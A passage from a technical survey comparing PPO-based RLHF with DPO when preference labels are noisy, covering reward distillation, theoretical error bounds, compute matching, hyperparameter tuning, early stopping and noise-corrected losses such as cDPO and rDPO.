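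Distillation produced policies with significantly higher gold scores than DPO or IPO when the longer summary won in half of the pairs or fewer, and also when it won in more than 60%. In the most misleading sets, the best results generally came from distilling five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. Fisch and colleagues built those subsets knowing what the bias was, which would be harder in practice.

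They also tried DPO with a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model, without an explicit reward model. This did no better than the distillation methods, which makes it less likely that distillation worked merely by restraining the policy.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data with no added bias, the explicit reward model contributed very little. The DPO policy beat the starting model 64.2% of the time, and the policy distilled from a single reward model beat it 65.6% of the time. When the two policies were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time and the rest were ties.

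A positive robustness gap would appear as a small advantage on ordinary data and a larger one on misleading data. But selecting unrepresentative pairs is different from mislabelling them, because a biased selection of correct labels creates a consistent but misleading link between length and preference, while random flips create no consistent pattern. Running the same comparison on flipped labels would measure the reward model's contribution much more directly than comparing DPO with PPO. It would still miss part of that contribution, because the distilled policy has to generalise to new responses through its own token probabilities.

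### What the theory predicts

In the simplest mathematical setting, it makes no difference whether the reward is explicit or implicit, even when labels are wrong. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, and that the policy's log-probabilities depend on the same features in the same way. Reward-model training and DPO then both become logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, and their unknown weights differ only by a scaling and a shift.

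Their analysis includes two kinds of label noise. For random flips at a known rate $\varepsilon$, they use a noise-corrected loss and show that the error in the estimated weights from $n$ pairs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The noise factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ is the same for both pipelines. The second kind of noise comes from an adversary who inspects the data and can set a share $\alpha$ of the labels to anything. The adversary adds an error proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ that more data cannot remove. If the adversary acts after the random flips, the noise correction magnifies this error by the same factor in both pipelines.

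Zhou and colleagues find that the two guarantees differ only in the coverage they require. DPO has the stricter requirement, as in the analysis by Song and colleagues. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, RLHF needs good coverage only for the policy it is compared with. This advantage comes from pessimism rather than fresh samples, because RLHF judges each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. Ordinary PPO does not do this, although Coste and colleagues took the lowest of several reward models' scores for a similar purpose. Zhou and colleagues also assume that both forms use the same features, which rules out the difference in generalisation that Razin and colleagues observed.

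Shi and colleagues ask what happens when the models cannot represent what they are supposed to learn. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the better pipeline depends on which model falls short:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the ideal policy? | Which pipeline gives the better policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and online DPO cannot always catch up |
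| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No | It depends, but they are equal if both models can represent the same rewards |

If the reward model is adequate but the policy model isn't, RLHF finds the best available policy, while DPO finds the one whose implicit reward best fits the labels, which may be worse. If the reward model is inadequate, it loses information that DPO could have used. If both models are inadequate in the same way, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO.

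*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a policy with a limited number of parameters can represent only some reward functions implicitly. The same is true of any explicit reward model of limited size, so this alone does not favour the policy or the reward model. Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect the policy to fall short more often. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token according to how the response is likely to turn out, which depends on the reward and on how the reference model tends to continue the text. This function is more complicated to learn, even when the reward itself is simple.

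They use this idea to construct a case where the explicit reward needs less data. Responses have two tokens, and the part of the reward still to be learned depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A suitable method can learn the explicit reward with a squared error on the order of $k\log d/n$. DPO's reward also depends on what might follow the first token, so all $d$ features matter and the error is on the order of $d/n$.

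The size of this advantage depends on how sparse real preferences are. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that an effective reward model needs between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, 50 of them relevant, $k \log d$ is about 345, which makes the explicit reward's error roughly a third of DPO's if the constants are similar. Achieving this requires a slow search for the right subset of features. A faster method also exploits sparsity, but its guaranteed error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error applies when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and for datasets that large the faster method's guarantee is weaker than $d/n$. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method, so the theorem shows that an advantage can exist but doesn't show that the standard PPO pipeline has it.

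The labels in this analysis follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they include minority preferences but no added flips. Flips would multiply both errors by the same factor, so DPO's larger error would grow more in absolute terms, as in Song and colleagues' coverage bounds. That points towards a positive robustness gap if sparse rewards are the main difference between the two forms.

Shi and colleagues also compared explicit and implicit rewards with GPT-2-Large on PKU-SafeRLHF, using between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs. The explicit rewards became more accurate than the implicit ones as the number of pairs fell. Flipping 30% of the labels in a set of 9,000 pairs leaves about as much information as cutting the set to 1,400 pairs, which is within the range they tested. The comparison is approximate because a network trained on the 9,000 noisy pairs can also memorise the roughly 2,700 wrong labels.

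## Matching compute and training data

The PPO pipeline differs from DPO in the form of its reward, but it also uses more compute and sometimes more data. It trains a reward model and a value network as well as the policy, generates new responses, and sometimes uses unlabelled prompts. A fair comparison has to give DPO similar resources, which first requires knowing how large the difference is.

### Counting operations

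A common rule of thumb is that running a language model takes 2 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and training it takes 6. Suppose every network has 7 billion parameters, the dataset has 60,000 pairs, and each sequence (a prompt and one response) is 500 tokens long. Each pair makes two sequences, so the dataset contains 60 million tokens. If PPO generates one response to each of 60,000 prompts, its sequences contain 30 million tokens.

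| Step | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DPO:** train the policy | 60 million | 6 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| **DPO:** run the reference model | 60 million | 2 | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| **PPO pipeline:** train the reward model | 60 million | 6 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| **PPO pipeline:** generate responses | 30 million | 2 | 0.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| **PPO pipeline:** run the reward, reference and value models | 30 million | 2 for each model | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
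| **PPO pipeline:** train the policy and value network, per pass | 30 million | 6 for each model | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |

DPO needs about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The PPO pipeline needs 6.7 × 10¹⁸ if it makes one optimisation pass over each batch of responses, and 1.4 × 10¹⁹ if it makes four. That is two to four times as much as DPO. More generally, with $N$ parameters per network, $k$ responses per prompt and $e$ passes per batch,

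$$C_{\mathrm{DPO}} = 8N\,T_{\text{pairs}}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{PPO}} = N\big[\,6\,T_{\text{pairs}} + k\,T_{\text{gen}}\,(8 + 12e)\big]$$

where $T_{\text{pairs}}$ is the number of tokens in the preference pairs and $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the number in one generated sequence for every prompt. Four responses per prompt, with one pass over each batch, would bring the PPO pipeline to 1.9 × 10¹⁹.

The estimate assumes the policy's probabilities are saved during generation. It leaves out padding, tuning runs and the part of the attention computation that grows with sequence length. Many pipelines use a smaller reward model or value network, which would lower the total.

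The assumed length of 500 tokens is reasonable for some datasets and too long for others. A prompt and response together come to about 410 tokens in UltraFeedback and 240 in HH-RLHF, based on the average lengths in *RLHF Workflow* (2024). Shorter sequences reduce both totals in the same proportion if the policy's own responses are about as long as those in the dataset.

### Why the difference in hours is larger

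A network processes all the tokens in a sequence at once during training but generates them one at a time, and each generation step has to read all the model's weights from memory. Unless many responses are generated together, the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

Generation accounts for only a tenth of the operations in the PPO stage in the estimate above, but it took more than 95% of the PPO training time in the 13-billion-parameter experiments by Ivison and colleagues. Training with PPO took about three days, including roughly ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

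Yet DPO may have used more operations than PPO. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO for three epochs, or passes over the dataset, but trained the reward model for one and made a single PPO pass over each batch. Under the assumptions above, three epochs of DPO take 1.0 × 10¹⁹ operations, 1.5 times as many as the PPO pipeline. If that estimate is roughly right, extra operations can't explain why PPO performed better.

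Training hours also depend heavily on the implementation. When Ivison and colleagues generated responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, PPO's training time fell from 60 hours to 12, with almost no change in the number of operations. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, probably because some responses came from a slightly outdated policy.

The value network's share of the operations also differs from its share of the time. A value network as large as the policy accounts for 40% of the operations in a one-pass PPO stage. But in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), PPO took 14.1 minutes per batch, while GRPO and RLOO, which have no value network, took 12.9 and 12.7, so removing it saved about a tenth of the time.

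### PPO and DPO on the same preference data

Ivison and colleagues matched the training data most closely, using the same labelled pairs and prompts for PPO and DPO. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, and cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. The scores below are averages over six categories of ability, which together cover 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

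| Dataset | Source of preferences | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Website votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Users | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | Language model | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO's average lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant, but the gaps in some categories were larger. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. The PPO models were also much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may account for some of the gain in reasoning.

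Ivison and colleagues then gave PPO a larger reward model, more reward data, or a broader set of prompts that added mathematics and coding questions. The number of prompts stayed the same. Each score in the last two columns is the trained policy's average.

| Reward model | Preference pairs | Reward model's RewardBench score | PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | PPO, broader prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
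| 13 billion parameters | 61,000 (UltraFeedback) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260,000 (mixed) | 79.8 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70 billion parameters | 61,000 (UltraFeedback) | 73.6 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70 billion parameters | 260,000 (mixed) | 73.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The larger reward model raised the policy's score by 0.6 points when both reward models were trained on UltraFeedback. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. But training the 70-billion-parameter reward model at 500 tokens per sequence takes 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, four times as many as one epoch of DPO on the 13-billion-parameter policy.

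More reward data greatly improved the smaller reward model's RewardBench score but slightly lowered the policy's own score. The broader prompts lowered the policy's average score with all four reward models. In a separate experiment with Llama 3 8B, the broader prompts lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9.

Extra prompts helped when they closely matched the test. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from the starting model's 46% to 62%. The smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with prompts from any other source.

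These additions can therefore explain very little of PPO's overall lead on the original labels, but they could matter more when labels are wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, 61,000 pairs carry about as much information as 10,000 clean ones, and 260,000 carry about as much as 42,000. A reward model trained on the larger set could look robust merely because it had more data. If the PPO pipeline uses extra labelled pairs, DPO should train on them too.

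Unlabelled prompts are harder to match, because offline DPO cannot use a prompt without a pair of responses. The simplest solution is to restrict PPO to the prompts in the preference pairs. The alternative is to generate responses to the extra prompts and label them with a reward model for DPO, but DPO then depends on an explicit reward model too.

### Does PPO gain more where labels are noisier?

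PPO's lead was smaller on HH-RLHF than on UltraFeedback, although the error detector Pan and colleagues used flagged far more labels in HH-RLHF. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also suggests that HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with, because reward models trained on it lost confidence faster as more labels were flipped.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method and had GPT-5.2 compare each trained model with the starting model. On HH-RLHF, DPO won 84.3% of comparisons and PPO won 80.9%. On UltraFeedback, DPO won 69.1% and PPO won 72.5%. PPO again did relatively better on UltraFeedback, the dataset with fewer flagged labels.

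This evidence against PPO's robustness is weak, because the two datasets differ in many other ways:

- **Annotators.** People labelled HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. GPT models also judge some of the benchmarks, which may favour whichever method fits GPT-4's preferences more closely.
- **Responses.** HH-RLHF responses average about 80 tokens and came from one early Anthropic model. UltraFeedback responses average about 245 tokens and came from 17 models of widely varying ability. HH-RLHF also has many more pairs of nearly identical responses, which are hard to label consistently.
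- **Room for improvement.** In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, DPO gained 1.0 point over the starting model on HH-RLHF and 4.2 on UltraFeedback. Two methods have less opportunity to differ when neither learns much.
- **Starting model.** He and colleagues first fine-tuned their HH-RLHF model on the preferred responses in that dataset, but used a different dataset, UltraChat, before training on UltraFeedback. Offline DPO therefore started closer to its training responses on HH-RLHF, which could explain its better result there.

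The leads are also uncertain. Ivison and colleagues list PPO's average score on UltraFeedback as 62.2 in their main results and 61.7 in a later table for the same set-up. This discrepancy is nearly half the 1.1-point difference between the leads on the two datasets. In the experiments by He and colleagues, PPO's win rate on HH-RLHF had a standard deviation of three points across three seeds, and a separate reward model scored PPO's responses higher than DPO's, whereas GPT-5.2 rated DPO's higher.

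A single category can also determine which method scores higher on average. On Chatbot Arena, PPO scored 12.1 points higher than DPO in safety and 4.5 points lower in total across the other five categories, so DPO would have been ahead without safety. A difference in average score between datasets may therefore be unrelated to label errors. Flipping labels within one dataset avoids most of these problems, because the prompts, responses and judge stay the same.

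### Why extra epochs are a poor match

The table lists several ways to give DPO as much compute as the PPO pipeline and what each would require under the estimate's assumptions.

| Use of the extra compute | To match PPO with one pass per batch | To match PPO with four passes per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Train DPO for more epochs | 2 epochs | About 4 epochs |
| Train a larger policy | 14 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
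| Train an ensemble of DPO policies | 2 policies | About 4 policies |
| Check the labels with reward models, then train DPO | 1 reward model | About 3 reward models |

Training for more epochs is the easiest option to implement, but it trains DPO on the same wrong labels again. Neural networks tend to learn the general pattern first and memorise individual errors later. *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021) describes this in classification networks, which learned mostly from the correctly labelled examples early in training, then memorised the wrong labels and became less accurate on test data.

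DPO seems to follow a similar course. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through five epochs of DPO on HH-RLHF. Before overfitting, the model rarely changed its ranking of a training pair. The loss fell mainly because the model became more confident about pairs it already ranked as labelled. A model that initially ranks a mislabelled pair correctly may therefore keep doing so for a while, and extra epochs give it more time to learn the wrong ranking.

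*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) suggests that a policy overfitted to wrong labels may rank ambiguous pairs against their labels, and that the DPO loss then makes large updates on those pairs too.

More epochs can make DPO worse even when no labels have been deliberately flipped. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), a second epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy on test pairs from 71.2% to 68.4% and the RewardBench score from 75.5% to 73.3%. Both scores measure how well the model ranks responses, so they can miss a decline in the text it generates. When He and colleagues trained DPO on HH-RLHF, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving after the policy's win rate had begun to fall.

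Suppose an experimenter flips 30% of the labels in a set of 60,000 pairs and trains DPO for four epochs to match PPO's compute. DPO trains on each of the 18,000 wrong labels four times, while the reward model trains on each of them once. PPO's repeated passes are over fresh responses, so they don't reuse the wrong labels. If DPO then degrades more, the extra epochs may be the reason. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO for three epochs, which would cause the same problem in a noise experiment. Early stopping would limit the damage but leave some of the extra compute unused.

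### Other uses of the same compute

**A larger policy** avoids repeating the labels but changes the model being tested. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K. DPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 31.2% to 49.1% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 75.8% to 83.9%. The larger model finished ahead although it gained only 8 points, compared with 18 for the smaller one. A larger policy could easily score higher with noisy labels because it was more capable before training. It also has more capacity to memorise errors and needs more compute to run after training.

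Comparing drops in score under label noise instead of raw scores would only partly solve this, because policies of different sizes gain different amounts from clean labels and so can lose different amounts when the labels are noisy.

**An ensemble** keeps the model size and the number of epochs fixed. The experimenter trains two or more DPO policies with different random seeds and combines them, for instance by averaging their weights or next-token probabilities. Chance errors in individual training runs should partly cancel, as they did when Coste and colleagues combined reward models. Averaging probabilities requires running every policy at test time. Averaging weights avoids this by producing a single model, but it may not work as well. *TPMM-DPO* merges models from different rounds of iterative DPO, which suggests that merging is practical, although those models come from one sequence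 of training rather than independent runs.

An ensemble is probably the best of the four options for testing whether compute alone explains PPO's robustness. It uses the same labels as ordinary DPO, adds no explicit reward model, and doesn't train any policy on a wrong label more often than ordinary DPO does.

**Checking the labels** is likely to help more, but it changes what the comparison tests. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model disagreed with 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. After those labels were reversed, DPO improved more over its starting model on both datasets. Training a reward model, scoring every pair with it and then running DPO takes 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, the same as the PPO pipeline with one pass per batch. Both methods would then use an explicit reward model, so any remaining gap would have to come from PPO's fresh responses or its optimiser.

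The reward model should not be used to check labels it was trained on, because it may have memorised them. One solution is to split the pairs in half, train a reward model on each half, and use each model to check the half it was not trained on. This takes no extra operations, but each model is trained on fewer labels. It is also hard to decide how much to filter, because the flip rate is unknown in practice. Zhang and colleagues, who used two reward models to filter each other's training data, chose a stronger filter setting for 40% flips than for 20%.

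DPO can also check labels with hardly any extra compute. *PLC-DPO* uses the policy's implicit reward to decide whether to trust a label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie. When every method trained for one epoch on data with no added label flips, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%. Better use of the labels can evidently improve DPO without matching PPO's compute.

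Ultra-DPO, a method from He and colleagues, spends the extra compute on generation instead. It trains on the fixed pairs, but the policy also generates several responses to each prompt and scores them with its implicit reward. Training then makes the responses that score above their prompt's average more likely. They report that this uses no more compute than a standard RLHF pipeline. It raised DPO's win rate from 84.3% to 87.8% on HH-RLHF and from 69.1% to 78.4% on UltraFeedback. They did not flip any labels, and an implicit reward that had memorised wrong labels could reinforce those errors on the new responses.

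### Recent comparisons at equal compute

No published study appears to have compared PPO and DPO on flipped labels with equal compute. In the closest recent work, Li used the same software, model family and training data for every method, but ran the online methods on two GPUs and DPO on one. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points more than DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO led by 1.5 points. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five methods including these two scored within 0.54 points of one another at 1.5 billion parameters. Because the gap varies this much with model size and task, it would be hard to attribute to any one resource.

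*Adaptive Margin RLHF* compared two versions of DPO trained for the same number of steps. The proposed method still took 1.24 times as long because it ran extra comparisons through frozen models. The paper argues that compute can improve a baseline only through more optimisation, so matching steps is enough. That may be true for two versions of offline DPO, but using compute for an ensemble or a label check can help in ways that more steps on the same pairs cannot.

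*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares online preference methods at nearly equal GPU-hours, based on single runs. It lists generated responses, preference queries, tokens, elapsed time and training stages separately. Two of its methods each generated eight responses per prompt, but one needed 16 judge evaluations and two stages of policy training, while the other needed 20 evaluations and one stage.

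Reporting hours and operations separately would be even more useful for PPO and DPO, because matching hours gives a very different baseline from matching operations. If Ivison and colleagues ran both methods on the same hardware, their original PPO pipeline took as long as seven or eight DPO runs. With the larger generation batch, it would have taken as long as two or three. The size of a DPO ensemble matched to PPO by hours would then depend on how many prompts PPO processed at a time.

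## Tuning, stopping time and noise correction

Two pipelines with the same compute and data can still differ in how well they are tuned. The robustness gap combines four scores, one with clean labels and one with noisy labels for each method, and poor settings can lower any of them.

### How much PPO depends on its settings

Xu and colleagues, whose PPO models beat DPO in every test, measured what their improvements to PPO contributed. They started from a basic version with batches of 64 responses and added three changes in turn. The first was advantage normalisation, which rescales each batch of advantages (how far responses scored above or below the value model's estimate) to a standard spread. They then used larger batches, and finally let the reference model slowly follow the policy as a moving average.

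| Version of PPO | HH-RLHF, average reward | APPS, introductory (%) | APPS, interview (%) | APPS, competition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

The APPS columns give the share of programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of five attempts. On the introductory problems, PPO's settings determined whether it beat iterative DPO, which solved 34.2%. Basic PPO scored 16 points lower than that, and tuned PPO scored 10 points higher. Normalisation added 20 points on these problems and large batches added 4, although Xu and colleagues credit large batches with the biggest benefit. These gains might have been different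 if the changes had been made in another order.

On dialogue, the three changes together raised the reward by only 0.012, about a ninth of PPO's lead over DPO. Most experiments with flipped labels use dialogue or summaries, so omitting a PPO technique probably matters less in those experiments than the programming results suggest. However, Xu and colleagues did not repeat the test with wrong labels, and PPO may be harder to keep stable when its reward model is noisy.

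Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less than PPO. They fixed DPO's learning rate at $10^{-6}$, tried several batch sizes and reported the best result. For PPO, they also kept the checkpoint with the highest validation score, a step they don't describe for DPO. On CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark, the DPO model solved no problems after one epoch and wrote meaningless code, although its starting model had solved 15.2% of them. DPO itself may have caused this collapse, but an unsuitable learning rate or stopping too late could also explain it.

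The starting model also affected DPO more than PPO. Xu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter code model using each method, both with and without fine-tuning it on APPS first. DPO's average score was 12.8% with fine-tuning and 0.24% without it, while PPO's was 15.1% with fine-tuning and 13.8% without it.

The setting most likely to interact with label noise is β. On HH-RLHF with the original labels, Xu and colleagues found:

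| β | PPO reward | DPO reward | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 | 0.107 |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 | 0.032 |

Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 removed 70% of PPO's lead. In theory, flipped labels act like a higher β because they shrink the learned rewards. For a 90% preference at a flip rate of 30%, a β of 0.1 restrains the ideal policy as much as 0.33 would with clean labels. Based on the table, a PPO run that kept β at 0.1 could lose 0.089 or more from this effect alone, while DPO might lose only 0.014. The robustness gap would then be about −0.075, and lowering β might remove it. This estimate is rough because real reward models don't shrink their scores exactly as the theory predicts, but it shows how fixed settings could hide an advantage of PPO.

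### Identical settings are not equal tuning

Kong and colleagues, who found the 33-point difference between explicit and implicit rewards, used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, a β of 0.1 and batches of 20 for every method. They left other settings at a software library's defaults. The same value can mean different things in different methods, so sharing settings may not make the comparison fair.

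In DPO, β multiplies the log-ratio, so reaching a reward margin of 0.85 with a β of 0.1 means changing the log-odds between two responses by 8.5. The reward-model loss has no β, and an explicit reward model can reach the same margin by changing the output of its last layer. There is therefore no reason to expect one learning rate to suit both, or to make both memorise wrong labels at the same speed.

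The learning rate for DPO was also high, at 300 times the rate that Xu and colleagues used. Kong and colleagues used QLoRA, which trains small added matrices on top of a frozen, compressed model and usually tolerates higher rates than training all the weights, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But without a sweep of learning rates, we cannot tell how much of DPO's collapse came from the implicit reward and how much from the learning rate.

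The unequal tuning in Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training is more informative, because offline training had the wider choice of settings and still performed worse. More tuning of the online runs could only have widened the difference, so unequal tuning cannot explain it. A claim that PPO is more robust would likewise be stronger if PPO kept its advantage when DPO was tuned more than PPO at every flip rate.

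Otherwise, equal tuning has to mean equal effort in searching for good settings. Sixteen trial runs cover DPO's few settings more thoroughly than PPO's many, so giving both methods the same number of runs favours DPO. Giving them the same amount of compute favours DPO further, because each DPO run uses less compute and DPO therefore gets more runs.

Running more trials also inflates the best validation score. If each score has a standard error of two points, the best of 16 equally good runs will score about 3.5 points too high, and the best of four about 2.1 points too high. Scoring the chosen run on fresh prompts removes this bias.

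### Why stopping time matters more when labels are wrong

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses what a model learns from flipped labels in a limited number of training steps. Most theory describes models trained until the loss reaches its minimum, but language model training usually stops well before that.

At the first step of DPO, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight. If 30% of labels are wrong, 70% of similar pairs push the model one way and 30% push it the other way, so the net push is in the same direction as with clean labels but only 40% as strong.

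Im and Li turn this into a guarantee for a simplified model in which responses are single tokens and only the last layer learns. The prompts form two clusters with opposite preferred responses. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the error rate on new pairs is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{provided that}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

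where $N$ is the number of pairs, $d$ is the size of the hidden representation, $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is packed and $c$ is a constant. With enough data, the flip rate can come close to one half without doing much harm.

The guarantee covers only the early part of training. For DPO, the number of steps it covers is proportional to $1/(\eta\beta^2)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so a rate ten times higher cuts that number to a tenth. The formula comes from the simplified model and can't predict when a real run will start to fail, but it is another reason to distrust a noise comparison made at a single high learning rate.

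Im and Li's analysis doesn't cover what happens later, but the gradient weights suggest an explanation. Suppose the model ranks a group of similar pairs correctly by a margin $m$. Correct labels raise the margin with a total weight of $0.7\,\sigma(-m)$, and wrong labels lower it with a total weight of $0.3\,\sigma(m)$. The two balance at $m = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. After that, the model can reduce the training loss further only by using details that distinguish one pair from another, which amounts to memorising the labels. At the balance point, each wrong label has a weight of 0.70 and each correct label 0.30, so a wrong label affects the gradient more than a correct one.

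The argument applies equally to an explicit reward model, so comparing a reward model trained for one epoch with a DPO policy trained for three would compare them at different stages of the process.

Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on short statements about an AI's behaviour, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with flip rates from 0 to 50% and averaging ten runs per setting. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on the behaviour where the model's representations of the two kinds of statement were further apart. An instruction-tuned version separated the statements more widely and was more robust. A three-billion-parameter model separated them less and was less robust. A reward model built on an instruction-tuned network could therefore look more robust than a DPO policy built on a base model, even if the form of the reward made no difference.

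### Choosing settings and checkpoints

Someone has to decide when to stop and which settings to keep, usually by checking accuracy on held-out pairs. If those pairs have random flips too, a model with true accuracy $a$ will have an expected measured accuracy of

$$\tilde a = (1-2\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon$$

Noisy validation labels can still identify the better model because its expected score remains higher, but the gap between models shrinks. With 40% of labels flipped, true accuracies of 90% and 80% become expected accuracies of 58% and 56%, and detecting this smaller difference takes at least 25 times as many pairs.

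A small set of clean labels can be very valuable. Kong and colleagues' method, PerpCorrect, uses clean pairs to find and reverse wrong labels. With 40% of the training labels flipped, DPO after PerpCorrect reached 81.4% accuracy with ten clean pairs, 94.2% with 30 and 95.4% with 50. But 50 pairs are too few for choosing between similar checkpoints, because an accuracy near 80% measured on them would have a standard error of almost six points.

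A comparison meant to show how the two methods perform in practice should use noisy labels to select settings and checkpoints for both, because a developer with unreliable training data will rarely have a large clean validation set. This selection should be repeated at each flip rate, using a large noisy validation set. A separate comparison can use clean labels for selection to show how well each method could do with perfect stopping. Giving clean labels to only one method would invalidate either comparison.

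Validation on noisy labels works only if the label errors are mostly random. If annotators consistently prefer confident false answers, a checkpoint that has learned to give such answers will score higher on validation.

PPO needs extra care because neither accuracy on fixed pairs nor the training reward shows when the policy has started exploiting its reward model. One solution is to train another reward model on held-out noisy pairs and use it to score samples from both the PPO and DPO policies. This model will also have errors, but the PPO policy will not have trained against them.

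### Correcting the loss for flips

A noise-corrected loss reduces the harm from wrong labels during training, which could also make the stopping time less critical. Write $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as labelled, $\ell(y_l, y_w)$ for the loss with the label reversed, and $\varepsilon'$ for the flip rate that the experimenter assumes. The two best-known variants are conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed, and robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues derived:

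$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon')\,\ell(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon'\,\ell(y_l,y_w)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon')\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon'\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon'}$$

The formulas differ in the sign of the second term and in the scaling, but they have nearly opposite effects. Let $A$ be the loss with the true label and $B$ the loss with the wrong one. If the assumed rate is correct, the average of the rDPO loss over possible flips is

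$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = A$$

The terms in $B$ cancel, so on average the model trains on the clean loss. For cDPO, the same calculation gives $(1-2\varepsilon+2\varepsilon^2)A + 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)B$, which is the average loss of ordinary DPO at a flip rate of $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. At a real flip rate of 40%, cDPO therefore behaves on average like ordinary DPO at a flip rate of 48%. It can still help by limiting how confidently the model fits any one label.

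*When Human Preferences Flip* uses a third approach, which keeps the logistic loss but passes the model's predicted preference $p$ through the flipping process first:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon')\,p + \varepsilon'(1-p)\big]$$

The gradient weights show how the losses treat errors. Suppose a model already ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 2.20 and the assumed flip rate is 40%.

| Loss | Weight if the label is right | Weight if the label is wrong |
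|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| cDPO | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| rDPO | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| Flipping applied to the prediction | 0.031 | 0.043 |

With rDPO and the third loss, the wrong label has only 1.4 times the weight of the right one, compared with nine times for ordinary DPO. All labels then count almost equally, much as they do at the first step of training, and the correct majority keeps its advantage for longer. cDPO's negative weight means that it pushes a correct margin back down once the margin exceeds $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon'}$, or 0.41 here.

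rDPO has a weakness in return. Its loss on a single pair has no lower limit, so a model that can memorise pairs can keep reducing the loss by making its margins ever larger. Overestimating the flip rate makes this worse, because the reversed term then outweighs the noise it should cancel. Underestimating it leaves some noise uncorrected: with a true rate of 30% and an assumed rate of 10%, rDPO behaves on average like DPO at 25%.

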